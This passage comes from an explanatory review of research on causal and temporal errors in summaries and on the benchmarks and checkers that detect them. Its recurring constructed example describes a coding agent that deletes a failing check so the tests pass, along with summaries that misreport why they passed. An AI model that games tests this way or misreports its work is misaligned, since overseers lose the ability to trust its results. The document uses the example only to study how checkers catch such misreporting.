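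To measure how common such problems were, Ahuja and colleagues used a Claude-based checker to look for contradictions within each text. It flagged 31% of the original tales and 45% of GPT-4o's summaries, the lowest rate for any model's summaries. The checker was right only 74% of the time on a separate test of short stories, so neither percentage is a reliable error rate. The increase between them is more informative, and it suggests that summarizing introduced contradictions. The checker would still miss most omitted reasons, because leaving out a reason usually doesn't create a contradiction.

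*Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models' summaries of 150 novels with the plot summaries on Wikipedia. Software matched each sentence to the chapters it described. The Wikipedia summaries skipped 22% of chapters on average, compared with 17% for GPT 5.4 and 24% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Several smaller models skipped more than 40%. The models' averages include summaries that they wrote from the title alone, and they skipped fewer chapters when given the full text.

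The full text also made the models concentrate more on the ends of novels than human writers did. This could produce summaries with many outcomes and too few of the events that led to them. But coverage is only a rough guide to whether a summary explains anything, because a sentence about Ines renting a house would count as coverage of chapter 1 even if the summary never mentioned the lead.

Summaries seem most likely to leave out small details. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (Deng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on whole novels averaging 101,000 tokens. The models wrote summaries that answered specific questions, and each summary was checked for how many of the relevant themes, supporting points and details it included. The models had the most trouble with the details. Half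 of the questions were about the story's progression, including causes and the order of events, but each question drew on a single passage of about 4,000 tokens, so the test didn't cover links between distant chapters.

A model may also supply a reason from memory when it summarizes a famous book. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarize 25 classics, five times from the full text and five times from memory, in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*. The models then judged which summaries were more complete. They usually preferred the summaries made from the full text, but for *Ulysses* and *The Count of Monte Cristo*, those from memory often did better. A model that explains a character's motives in a classic may therefore be repeating what it learned from other summaries, and could do worse with a new novel. Deng and colleagues avoided this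 problem by using mostly books published after January 2025.

Newer models write so smoothly that readers may be less likely to notice a missing or false reason. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, three other models and human writers, using five sets of documents that included some very long texts. On average, the raters scored the human summaries higher for faithfulness and informativeness, but preferred those by GPT-5.4 and Claude for coherence. Annotators who saw only the summaries, as in the 2023 study, would probably have fewer questions about those by these models, even where the reasons were wrong.

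## The FRANK benchmark and checks that score one claim at a time

The readers who judged summaries of novels worked from lists of short claims, and much software now checks summaries in a similar way. Splitting a summary into claims makes it easier to check, but the split can drop a word such as "because" before anyone checks that word against the source. How much this matters depends partly on how often summaries contain wrong causal or temporal links, which researchers can count only if they have a label for them.

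FRANK, the collection of labelled news summaries that Pagnoni and colleagues published in 2021, has a label for causal and temporal errors. Earlier studies of summaries only separated factual from hallucinated content.

### Seven types of error

The examples in this table are mostly faulty summaries of an article about the first Ebola vaccine, which the US drug regulator approved in 2019.

| Where the error lies | Type | Example |
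|---|---|---|
| Within one statement | Predicate | The regulator "rejected" the vaccine |
| Within one statement | Entity | The regulator approved a COVID-19 vaccine |
| Within one statement | Circumstance | The approval came in 2014 |
| Between statements | Coreference | "They" refers to nobody the summary has mentioned |
| Between statements | Link | Scientists ran the trials, then sequenced the virus's DNA |
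| Not checkable | Out of article | China has begun trials of its own |
| Not checkable | Grammar | The sentence is too garbled to mean anything |

In the article, the sequencing comes before the trials. The link category covers errors of order like this one, as well as wrong causes and other incorrect connections between statements.

FRANK contains 2,250 summaries, all written by models that are now long outdated. Five models each summarized 250 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and four each summarized 250 from XSum, a collection of BBC articles. Three crowd workers judged each sentence, with the rest of the summary in view so that they could notice errors spanning several sentences. They first decided whether the sentence was factual and, if it wasn't, chose one or more types of error.

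Workers had to pass a qualifying test that contained every type of error. To catch careless workers, the researchers also added altered sentences to the real task. The alterations were negations, swapped pronouns, scrambled words and sentences from other articles. None was a wrong link, so a worker who had stopped noticing wrong links could still have passed this check.

The workers' majority verdicts agreed closely with an expert's (0.86, where 1 is perfect). The workers agreed with one another much less about the type of error, scoring only 0.39 even for sentences that all three considered wrong. When only two workers chose "link", the third sometimes chose "predicate" or "entity", so the counts for individual types are less reliable than the overall error rates.

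### One mistake, two categories

A summary that swaps cause and effect can fall into either of two FRANK categories, depending on its grammar. In the constructed log of the coding agent, deleting a check made the tests pass. Two summaries might reverse this:

- "The pass produced the deletion." This is a single statement with its two roles swapped. FRANK's definition of an entity error includes such swaps.
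- "The tests passed, so the agent deleted the check." Both statements are true, but "so" connects them the wrong way round. This is a link error.

FRANK's count of link errors therefore leaves out some causal inversions, and its much larger count of entity errors includes an unknown number of them. FRANK also splits temporal errors across categories, counting a wrong date as a circumstance error even when it reverses the order of two events, as it did in the note about ramipril and the cough.

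Swapped roles were already a known problem. PAWS, a 2019 test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, used pairs with nearly the same words in a different order, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". Models trained on older paraphrase collections did badly until their training included similar pairs. But PAWS tested single sentences, and a model that learned to tell those flights apart could still accept two true statements wrongly joined by "so".

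### Rare errors, or rarely counted?

Link errors made up about 3% of the errors in FRANK, compared with 36% for entity errors and 27% for information that wasn't in the article. This is partly because XSum summaries are one sentence long, which leaves almost no room for a wrong link between sentences. 92% of the XSum summaries contained an error, compared with 43% of the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, so nearly two-thirds of the faulty summaries came from XSum. Among the models that wrote longer summaries, the share of link errors ranged from zero to 9%.

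Pagnoni and colleagues write that the XSum half has no link errors, although their table shows 1% for one of its models. A single sentence can contain a false link, as "The tests passed because the agent updated the library" does, but workers may have given such sentences a different label.

Once a type of error looks rare, later researchers have less reason to label it. *FRSUM* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested a way of training models to get names and numbers right. Its annotators used FRANK's types but combined link, coreference and grammar errors as "other", because these seldom appeared. With 100 articles from each collection, no model averaged more than 1.5 "other" errors, while the total for one model reached 103.5. Combining the types made sense for a study of names and numbers, but it meant the results couldn't show whether the training had made wrong links more or less common.

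Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, combined nine labelled collections, including FRANK, into a larger benchmark called AggreFact. When they merged the error types, they dropped discourse errors, which include link and coreference errors, describing them as uncommon and absent from most of the collections. But most of the collections had no label for discourse errors. Several recorded only whether a summary was consistent with its article, or whether an error distorted the source or added to it. Among the labelling schemes that Tang and colleagues list, only FRANK's has a category for link errors, so their absence from the other collections is little evidence of how common they are.

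*Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer benchmark with four error types: information from outside the article, wrong entities, wrong relations, and sentences that contradict the source. Its definition of a wrong relation mentions verbs, prepositions and adjectives, but not conjunctions such as "because". So an annotator who found a false "because" would have to decide whether it contradicted the source or added information from outside it.

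The main faithfulness score in that benchmark is simpler still:

faithfulness = sentences without an error ÷ all sentences

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest of eight models in English, at 89.4%. A sentence with a false cause lowers this score as much as one with a misspelled name that changes who was involved. Someone choosing a model to summarize accident reports would probably want to know which kind of error the other 10.6% of sentences contained.

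*Learning to Verify Summary Facts with Fine-Grained LLM Feedback* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2024) keeps FRANK's link category and trains a small model, Llama-3-8B, on error labels from a larger one. After training, the model correctly named 20% of link errors, up from none, and 52.5% of entity errors, up from 29%. Random guessing would get 14.3%. Link errors are rare in the test collections, so the 20% probably rests on very few examples.

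### What the early checkers noticed

Pagnoni and colleagues also tested automatic checkers by correlating their scores with the workers' judgments. They then removed one group of errors at a time and measured how far the correlation fell. A large drop meant the checker had been detecting those errors.

DAE did best on discourse errors. It splits a sentence into grammatical links between pairs of words, such as the link between "deleted" and "check", and checks whether the source supports each one. FactCC, which was trained on artificial mistakes such as swapped pronouns, barely responded to discourse errors. Two checkers that generate questions about the summary and compare the answers with the article correlated negatively with these errors. Even DAE was weak overall, with a correlation of 0.16, where 1 would be perfect.

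These results may mostly reflect coreference errors rather than causal ones. Coreference errors were about three times as common in FRANK as link errors, so a checker could do well on the combined group by detecting only pronoun errors. The same problem affects the finding that discourse errors made up a larger share of the newer models' mistakes in FRANK. For BART, one of those models, coreference errors accounted for 33% and link errors for 4%.

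*Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (Guo, Clavel and colleagues, 2022) used FRANK's labels to compare three checkers, including a newer version of DAE. All three generally did worst on discourse errors. Guo and colleagues find this unsurprising for DAE, because it judges each tie between words independently, so it can't detect an error that spans several ties.

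This seems to contradict the earlier result for DAE, but both the checker and the calculation had changed. The newer version of DAE was trained on human labels, and in their calculation Guo and colleagues reversed the labels for one type of error instead of removing those errors. They also report that the other two checkers responded to discourse errors in XSum, but XSum contained hardly any, so this result deserves little weight.

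### How the checks work

Many checkers rely on entailment. One text entails another if someone who accepts the first should also accept the second. "The agent deleted the failing check" entails "The agent deleted a check". SummaC, the name of a checker as well as of the benchmark that uses balanced accuracy, applies this to sentences:

1. It splits the source and the summary into sentences.
2. A model estimates how strongly each source sentence entails each summary sentence.
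3. For each summary sentence, SummaC keeps the highest of these scores.
4. It averages the scores it has kept.

The formula, as Katwe, Balabantaray and colleagues (2026), in *A Grounded and Decomposed Framework for Relation-Level Hallucination Evaluation in Abstractive Summarization*, give it, amounts to this:

SummaC score = average, over all summary sentences, of the best entailment score from any one source sentence

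An average doesn't depend on the order of its parts, so shuffling a summary's sentences wouldn't change its score, even if the new order made the tests seem to pass before the agent touched anything. The third step might also give a low score to a correct summary. If the source describes an event in one sentence and explains it in the next, neither sentence alone supports a statement that correctly joins the two with "because".

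Claim decomposition uses smaller pieces. A sentence can contain four facts of which only one is wrong, and checking them separately shows which. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, describe the usual procedure:

1. A language model splits each sentence into short claims that make sense by themselves.
2. A search program finds evidence for each claim, for example in the source document.
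3. Another model labels each claim as supported or not supported.
4. The checker combines the labels, either by calculating the share of supported claims or by passing a text only if every claim has support.

Checkers differ greatly in how finely they split a text. In tests on chatbot answers, FActScore, a widely used checker, produced about 23 claims per text, the method of Magomere and colleagues about eight, and a third method fewer than two. Whenever a checker puts two events in separate claims, it can lose the causal or temporal link between them.

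### Scoring the agent's log twice

Suppose that a summary of the log wrongly credits the library update:

"The tests failed. The agent updated the date library and deleted a check. The tests then passed because of the update."

A checker that extracts only the events produces the first four claims in this table. The last row adds the link as a separate claim.

| Claim | Does the log support it? |
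|---|---|
| The tests failed. | Yes |
| The agent updated the date library. | Yes |
| The agent deleted a check. | Yes |
| The tests later passed. | Yes |
| The update made the tests pass. | No, the check still failed after the update |

events only: 4 ÷ 4 = 100%

events and link: 4 ÷ 5 = 80%

The summary gets full marks if the list of claims to check includes only the events. Adding the link between them exposes the error, but the penalty shrinks as the summary gets longer. A summary with 19 true claims and one false link would score 95%, which many people would consider good. Passing a text only if every claim has support would solve this, but a long summary would then fail for one trivial slip. A separate score for links seems more useful, and in this example it would be zero out of one.

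The same change works for an inversion. "The tests passed, so the agent deleted the check" scores two out of two when the checker counts only the events, and two out of three when it adds the claim that the agent deleted the check because the tests had passed.

Checking each link extracted from a summary doesn't work for omissions, because an omission leaves no false link to extract. To find a missing link, a checker has to start from the log, list its important links, and look for each one in the summary.

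Min and colleagues already do something similar for content in general. They list each document's key facts and measure what share of them a summary includes. If "the tests passed because the agent deleted the failing check" were on the list, the summary would score lower for leaving it out.

Another safeguard is to check the splitting itself. *DecMetrics* (2025) proposes a set of measures for this, including a check of whether the separate claims together entail the original sentence. "The agent updated the library" and "The tests passed" don't entail that the update made the tests pass, so this check should detect that the splitting lost the causal link. But the check relies on an entailment model, and if that model inferred the missing link, as readers do, the check would miss the loss.

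### True statements in a false order

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) tested this weakness in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* with MontageLie, a benchmark they built from 1,303 accurate summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into a sequence of events, and a program shuffled them. GPT-4o-mini then wrote a new summary one event at a time, with instructions to treat each event as happening after everything already in the text.

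In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, and she goes out with John only after she and Mike break up. In the reordered version, each event is still true, but the outing comes first, so it seems to have provoked the violence and makes Amy seem at fault.

The researchers controlled the difficulty by counting pairs of events:

shuffle degree = pairs of events in the wrong order ÷ all pairs of events

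At the easy level, 80% to 90% of the pairs were in the wrong order, and at the extreme level 5% to 15% were. A summary of the agent's log that puts the deletion first, the update second and the pass third reverses one of three pairs. Its shuffle degree of 33% would make it "hard", the level just below extreme. People reviewed 200 of the false summaries and found that nearly all kept the original events but changed the meaning.

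The table shows how well each checker separated sound summaries from false ones. The measure, AUC-ROC, is the chance that a checker gives a higher score to a randomly chosen sound summary than to a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing scores 50%.

| Checker | Unit it judges | Easy | Extreme | Average of four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Short claim | 50.9% | 49.7% | 50.5% |
| SummaC, basic version | Sentence | 51.1% | 51.7% | 51.6% |
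| SummaC, trained version | Sentence | 56.5% | 55.7% | 55.9% |
| AlignScore | Sentence | 56.5% | 56.3% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole summary | 68.8% | 58.6% | 64.2% |

FActScore did no better than chance even when almost every pair of events was in the wrong order. It used GPT-4o-mini to judge its claims, so the gap of nearly 14 points between the first and last rows comes from the procedure, not the model. Newer models would probably do better when they read the whole summary, given how well GPT-5 handled stories told in reverse. A newer model wouldn't help FActScore nearly as much, because FActScore loses the order of events when it splits the summary into claims, before the model judges any of them.

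MontageLie also includes accurate summaries that deliberately tell events out of order, for instance with a flashback. GPT-4o-mini scored these similarly to the originals, so it evidently wasn't just comparing the order in which events were mentioned.

These results show that a text can get a perfect score from a claim-based checker and still tell a false story. They don't measure how often real summaries mislead in this way, because the errors were planted in texts designed to deceive.

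Zheng and colleagues propose a checker, DoveScore, which verifies each event and then compares the order of events with the source. It did over 8% better than existing checkers that work on sentences or claims. But a check of events and their order could still miss a false causal claim. In "The tests passed because the agent updated the library", the update did come before the pass, even if it didn't cause it.

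### Checkers that keep the link

Some newer methods try to preserve links when they split a text into claims. Magomere and colleagues instruct their model to first list any relations that a sentence needs for its meaning, including causal and temporal ones, and then write claims that preserve them. With these instructions, the sentence about the library update should produce a claim that the update made the tests pass.

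They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to do this and tested it on chatbot answers, such as short biographies checked against Wikipedia, not on summaries. It scored 71.75 out of 100, about two points more than VeriScore, an earlier method that used the same base model. With the instructions but not the training, the same model scored slightly below VeriScore. These scores cover every kind of claim, so any benefit for causal claims could be larger or smaller.

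*TriQua* (2026) has a model write each fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object, and attach labelled qualifiers to it. A qualifier could hold a reason or a time that the triplet alone would omit.

Splitting a sentence can even help a checker detect a false causal claim, if one of the resulting claims states the causal link. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives an example from a collection of scientific claims. A sentence states that a gene variant, APOE4, increases two processes associated with Alzheimer's disease, "causing" certain neurons to degenerate. The checker accepted the whole sentence, apparently because the evidence supported most of it. After the split, it correctly rejected the separate claim that APOE4 causes the degeneration.

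That split also changed the claim slightly. The original could mean that the two processes cause the degeneration, whereas the new claim attributes it directly to APOE4. The verdict was still right in this case, but in a longer causal chain, a split that skips a step could lead a checker to approve the claim even though the summary got that step wrong.

A claim about a link between events is only useful if the model that judges it rejects it when the source has no evidence for the link. If the log didn't include the second failure or the reason for the pass, the strict rule in *Averaging Bias* would still reject the claim that the update made the tests pass, but a rule that allowed reasonable implications might accept it. Such a rule should allow a causal implication only if the source leaves no other plausible explanation.

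### What events and triples can represent

Other recent methods turn both texts into structured records before comparing them. Any link that the records can't represent doesn't affect the score.

*Event-based evaluation of abstractive news summarization* (You, Touileb and colleagues, 2025) compares the events in a summary with those in the article or in a summary written by a person. For each event, a program records the type, the participants and their roles. If a sentence says that police arrested over 450 people, the program records an arrest with those people as the victims. The score is the average of the overlaps in event types, roles and participants.

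A hypothetical summary saying that protests broke out and police then arrested over 450 people would get the same score as one saying that the arrests came first and the protests followed, because both contain the same events. The researchers tested the method on Norwegian news, where summaries by all six models overlapped more with the articles (83.7% to 89.9%) than summaries by people did (81.2%). A summary can evidently score high by staying close to the article's events without explaining them.

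Katwe and colleagues compare the subject-verb-object triples in a summary with those in the article and in a summary written by a person, and calculate a score called the Relation Hallucination Index. They want to detect exaggerated causal links, among other errors, but whether their method can detect one depends on how the writer phrased it.

Their program extracts a triple when a verb has one noun as its subject and another as its object. From "The update fixed the tests" it would extract *update, fix, test*. The log contains no such triple, so the false claim would lower the score. The program could also distinguish "The deletion caused the success" from "The success caused the deletion", because swapping the nouns produces a different triple.

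But the published procedure has no step for clauses beginning with "because" or "after", and it produces no triple for a verb without an object, such as "passed". From "The tests passed because the agent updated the library", the program would extract only *agent, update, library*, which is true. If an editor replaced "The update fixed the tests" with this sentence, the summary would still make the false causal claim, but the score would no longer reflect it.

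## The LongNovel benchmark: planted causal and temporal errors

*LongNovel*, a benchmark from August 2026, tests how well models find errors when they check a whole summary against its whole source. Checking this way avoids losing the word "because" when sentences are split, but a model may still overlook a false cause. The sources are excerpts from novels, each about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens long. The benchmark labels wrong causes and wrong order separately from six other types of error, so it can show whether they are harder to find. It can't show how often models make these errors when they write summaries, because the researchers planted many of them.

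### Eight types of error

The examples in this table are constructed. They misreport the novel in which Ines, a doctor, finds lead in the water from the school pump, quarrels with the mayor over her rent, and then breaks the pump to protect the children.

| Type | Faulty statement |
|---|---|
| Entity | Ines rents a house from the schoolteacher. |
| Numerical | Ines breaks three pumps. |
| Relation | Ines quarrels with the mayor, her brother. |
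| Logical inversion | Ines doesn't keep her promise. |
| Event | Ines repairs the pump. |
| Temporal | Ines breaks the pump and later quarrels with the mayor over the rent. |
| Causal | Ines breaks the pump because of the quarrel over the rent. |
| Event fabrication | Ines writes to a newspaper about the lead. |

A temporal error inverts or scrambles the order of events in the narrative. A causal error adds causal relationships "inconsistent with or unsupported by the source text". It may link unrelated events, swap cause and effect, or replace the real reason for an outcome with an irrelevant one. A logical inversion turns a statement into its opposite, like the silent inversions in summaries of claims that models reject.

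The causal category doesn't include every false motive, because the researchers count made-up thoughts and feelings as event fabrications. "Ines breaks the pump out of hatred for the mayor" could belong to either category.

No error category covers omissions. The models score each summary from 0 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counts as sound. Under their instructions, omissions do not lower the score, and a summary with simplified causes can still get a 3. "Ines quarrels with the mayor and breaks the school pump" would therefore pass, although it leaves out the lead and suggests the wrong motive.

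Under the guidelines, human reviewers also excuse some errors of order. A summary may merge one person's actions into a single sentence, but reversing the actions of different people counts as an error. By that rule, the misleading summary "The agent deleted the check, then updated the library, and the tests passed" might be acceptable, because the same agent took both actions. Anyone who adapts the benchmark to agents' logs, where one agent often does everything, would need a stricter rule.

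### Natural and planted errors

Most of the sound summaries were based on summaries written by people. Annotators summarized 29 Chinese novels section by section, and English chapters with human summaries came from BookSum, an existing collection. Gemini 3 Pro then condensed the summaries of consecutive sections into one summary of 900 to 1,500 words.

The faulty summaries came from two sources. Some contain errors that models made on their own. GPT-4o and two open models wrote summaries, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored them independently, and Gemini 3 Flash made the final decision based on both assessments.

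For the others, the researchers had a model rewrite a human summary to include a particular type of error. The model planted temporal errors by swapping two events. It planted causal errors by either reversing a cause and its effect or presenting the earlier of two unrelated events as the cause of the later one. In the prompt's example, one person buys flowers and another later invites a friend to dinner. The faulty version states that the flowers caused the invitation, which is the *post hoc ergo propter hoc* fallacy.

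The test set has 600 summaries, with 200 at each of the two shorter lengths and 100 at each of the two longer ones. Of these, 300 are faulty: 156 contain planted errors and 144 contain errors that models made on their own. Of the 300 sound summaries, 212 are based on human summaries. GPT-4o or an open model wrote the other 88, which Gemini 3 Flash judged sound.

### Longer excerpts

The table shows balanced accuracy in percent, by excerpt length in tokens. MiniCheck-7B is a small model trained to judge whether a source supports a claim.

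| Model | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 78.5 | 81.0 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 78.5 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 74.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5 | 66.5 | 68.0 | 67.0 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 75.5 | 73.5 | 68.0 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 59.0 | 57.5 | 59.7 | 58.0 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 50.0 | 39.2 | 42.0 | 31.0 |

Results can fall below the 50% expected from guessing because a model that fails to give a valid score is marked wrong. On long excerpts, some small models repeated themselves endlessly or wrote a new summary instead of judging the one they were given.

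The researchers conclude that performance declines with length, but DeepSeek-v4-flash, which did best overall, improved slightly. GPT-5.2-chat fell from 81% at 64,000 tokens to 74% at 100,000, but this could be chance. With only 100 summaries at each length, its true score could be anywhere from 73% to 88% at the shorter length and from 65% to 82% at the longer one.

Models with similar declines can also fail in opposite ways. DeepSeek-v3 approved more summaries, both faulty and sound, of the longest excerpts than of the shortest. The share of faulty summaries it caught fell from 58% to 36%, while the share of sound summaries it passed rose from 93% to 98%. GPT-5.2-chat caught about the same share of faulty summaries at both lengths (77% and 78%), but the share of sound summaries it passed fell from 80% to 70%. For someone who relies on a checker to find false causes, DeepSeek-v3's decline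 is more dangerous than GPT-5.2-chat's, which mostly wastes time.

The longer excerpts come from different passages than the shorter ones and have longer summaries, with more statements to check. A cleaner test of the effect of length would keep the summary and the relevant passage the same and add more of the novel around that passage.

### Order and cause were hardest to check

The researchers measured recall for each error type by comparing each model's explanation with the known errors. An error counted as found only if the explanation pointed to it.

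GPT-5.2-chat found 82.81% of the numerical errors but only 36.25% of the temporal ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on event errors, at 78.71%. The researchers describe temporal and causal errors as the hardest for all the models to detect, though their text doesn't include GPT-5.2-chat's percentage for causal errors.

The gap between numerical and temporal errors is probably too large to be due to chance. The paper's text doesn't give the counts behind these percentages, but they match 53 out of 64 and 29 out of 80. If those are the counts, the true rates could plausibly be 72% to 90% for numerical errors and 27% to 47% for temporal ones, and these ranges are far from overlapping.

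MiniCheck-7B found no temporal or causal errors, but it flagged only 4 of the 300 faulty summaries overall, so this is weak evidence that those types are especially hard to detect.

A checker can catch a wrong number by finding the passage it contradicts. When a summary puts two events in the wrong order, the novel still supports each event on its own, so the checker has to find both passages and work out which event happened first. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), a test of claims about whole novels, similarly found that models did much better when they could judge a claim from a single sentence than when they had to reason about the whole book.

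Causes are also difficult to check because a novel may only imply them. In *PubMedCausal* (2026), a collection of biomedical passages, a trained classifier recognized 84.4% of causal passages with at least one explicit marker such as "because", but only 49.6% of those in which every causal link was implicit. The classifier looked for causes in the source, not for errors in a summary, but a checker that misses the real cause in a novel will have trouble recognizing that a summary gives the wrong one.

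### A correct verdict with a missed cause

A model can flag a faulty summary without noticing its causal error. Suppose a summary reads:

"Ines rents a house from the schoolteacher. They quarrel over the rent, so Ines breaks the school pump."

The summary names the wrong landlord and gives the wrong reason for breaking the pump. The models were told to report every error. A model that notices only the landlord error will correctly call the summary faulty and get full credit in balanced accuracy, but its recall for causal errors in this summary is zero. An editor who relied on its explanation would change "schoolteacher" to "mayor" and publish the false motive.

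*One Thousand and One Pairs* found that models often give a wrong explanation for a correct verdict. A model can also identify a summary's errors and still reach the wrong verdict. In one of the published cases, Qwen3-8B listed four types of error in a summary, including a disordered timeline, but gave it a passing score of 3.

Models sometimes flag a causal claim that the summary doesn't make. In one story, a man promises another man a high title in return for his help, and the other man tells him to wait. The summary reports the promise and then the reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected the summary partly on the grounds that the promise hadn't caused the reply. The researchers count the summary as sound, though the objection has some basis, since readers often infer a cause from two statements placed side by side.

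### What improved the scores

The researchers tried several ways to help the models. The table shows balanced accuracy in percent before and after each change.

| Change | Model | 64,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0 → 67.0 | 67.0 → 75.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | DeepSeek-v3 | 68.0 → 62.0 | 67.0 → 61.0 |
| Retrieval | GPT-5.2-chat | 81.0 → 83.0 | 74.0 → 75.0 |
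| Retrieval | DeepSeek-v3 | 68.0 → 51.0 | 67.0 → 50.0 |
| Fine-tuning | Qwen3-32B | 59.7 → 75.0 | 58.0 → 72.0 |
| Fine-tuning | Qwen3-8B | 53.3 → 80.0 | 48.0 → 76.0 |

Step-by-step reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 at three of the four lengths, hurt DeepSeek-v3 at all four, and made little difference to GPT-5.2-chat. The order of the prompt mattered more for Claude. At 64,000 tokens, it scored 68% with the summary after the excerpt, as in the main results, but only 40% with the summary first.

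**Retrieval** means finding the passages in the source that are relevant to a statement. The researchers split each summary into pieces of about 75 characters and had the model compare each piece with a matching part of the excerpt. If a piece failed, the model checked it again against the full excerpt. A summary passed only if all its pieces passed.

This rule punishes a model that makes occasional mistakes. Suppose it correctly passes 95% of sound pieces, and a sound summary has 30 of them. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it passes the whole summary is:

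0.95³⁰ ≈ 21%

At 64,000 tokens, DeepSeek-v3 passed 16% of the sound summaries with retrieval and 98% without it. GPT-5.2-chat made fewer mistakes on the pieces and improved slightly with retrieval.

Retrieval may be especially unsuitable for detecting errors of order because, like claim decomposition, it can separate the two events. The researchers don't report whether retrieval changed recall for temporal or causal errors.

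**Fine-tuning**, or further training on examples of the task, produced the largest gains. It made Qwen3-8B, a small open model, about as accurate as GPT-5.2-chat. At 100,000 tokens, the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B passed 98% of the sound summaries but caught only 54% of the faulty ones. GPT-5.2-chat caught 78%, so it would be the better choice for someone who most wants to avoid missing errors, even though its balanced accuracy was two points lower.

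Some of the gain may come from learning what planted errors look like, because the researchers made the training summaries by the same two methods as the test summaries. When they trained Qwen3-8B only on summaries that models had written themselves, it scored 61% at 64,000 tokens, compared with 80% after training on the full set. They take this as evidence that the planted errors are good training material, but the full set was also nearly three times as large, and more than half of the faulty test summaries had planted errors. Separate scores for the natural errors would help show whether the training is useful on ordinary summaries.

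**Voting** among three models barely improved the scores. The researchers counted a summary as faulty if at least two models flagged it. The best combination, of DeepSeek-v4-flash, GPT-5.2-chat and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 83% at 64,000 tokens and 82% at 100,000, no better than DeepSeek-v4-flash alone.

Voting works only when the models miss different errors. *C2-Faith* (2026) compared three judges on chains of reasoning with planted steps that didn't follow causally from the ones before. All three judges caught the same 79.8% of the examples. Only GPT-4.1 missed another 40, so a majority vote would have caught them. A vote wouldn't catch an error in the order of events that most models overlook, which may often happen with novels.

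### Doubts about the labels

Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than the ones models make naturally. A bouquet that causes a dinner invitation is odd enough to attract attention, whereas a model's own mistake is more likely to give the usual reason for that kind of event, like the "worsening control" in the diabetes summary. But swapping two events in a summary doesn't always create a clear error. If nothing in the text indicates which came first, the summary may only mention them in a different order. Some of the temporal errors that GPT-5.2-chat missed could be swaps like this.

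For the natural errors, models decided which summaries were faulty, and models are poor at noticing false causes and events in the wrong order. Some summaries labelled as sound may therefore contain such errors, and a checker that found one would be penalised for it.

Human review reduces these problems but doesn't remove them. Two reviewers checked 204 of the 600 summaries, which included 23 causal errors and 34 temporal ones. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was perfect for causal errors (1.0) and lowest for temporal ones (0.82). These scores are high, so vague categories can't explain most of the models' misses.

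But the reviewers had an easier task than the models. They saw each faulty summary next to a sound counterpart, so they could look for the differences and check those against the novel, while the models saw one summary at a time. The reviewers' agreement therefore doesn't show that people would find more of the errors than the models under the same conditions. Readers of much shorter stories missed many errors when they checked summaries without a counterpart.

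Newer models may do better. OpenAI and Anthropic have replaced the models tested here, and DeepSeek-v4-flash's overall score was 16 points higher than DeepSeek-v3's at 100,000 tokens. The paper's text doesn't break down that score by error type, so the improvement could have come mostly from errors that were already easy to find.

### Outside fiction

The pattern doesn't hold for short conversations. In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) studied summaries that Llama 3.3 70B wrote of 192 dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, each with 4 to 20 turns. The researchers planted no errors. Human annotators labelled ten types of error in the summaries, including turns in the wrong order.

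A typical ordering error occurs when a summary tidies up a conversation. For example, a person asks for something, the assistant asks a clarifying question, and the person answers. The summary merges the request with the answer, then reports the assistant's question as if it had come last. A reader might conclude that the assistant had ignored the person's answer.

GPT-5 scored 78.4% in balanced accuracy on wrong-order errors and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 73.4%, among the best results for either model. Both scored about 73% on a category that includes invented reasons, such as saying that someone asked for a steak recipe "probably because they were hungry". The hardest category was changed meaning, such as exaggeration or a question reported as a statement, where GPT-5 scored 55.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 51.6%.

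Short texts are one likely reason for the difference, since a model can easily compare two turns of a brief conversation. The prompts also differed: Ramnath and colleagues asked about one type of error at a time and gave examples of it, while the prompt for the novels covered every type at once. A checker might therefore find more ordering errors in a long text if asked to look only for those. The scores aren't comparable, because balanced accuracy also counts how often a checker correctly passes summaries without errors.

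Clinical records give more mixed evidence. When *CliniCIRCA* built timelines from 52 mental health notes, human reviewers found 608 temporal errors and a model acting as judge found 602. However, the judge missed 169 (96.6%) of the 175 errors in which the timeline gave an overly specific time for a patient's earlier medication or personal details. These errors concerned when events happened rather than their order, but they show that a judge can report about the right number of timing errors and still miss nearly all of one kind.

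*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted eight types of fault in records of clinical tasks. LLM judges scored 0.83 to 0.93 for wrong patient identifiers, doses, units and codes, on a scale where 0 means they couldn't tell faulty records from sound ones. Missing steps and misused evidence were generally harder to detect. But misreported clinical values were among the hardest faults, at 0.45, so even a wrong value can be difficult to catch when the checker has to trace it through a long record.

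## Agents that continue from summaries of their own work

Agents summarize their own logs and then continue from the summary, so a false cause in the summary can change what they do next.

### How compaction works

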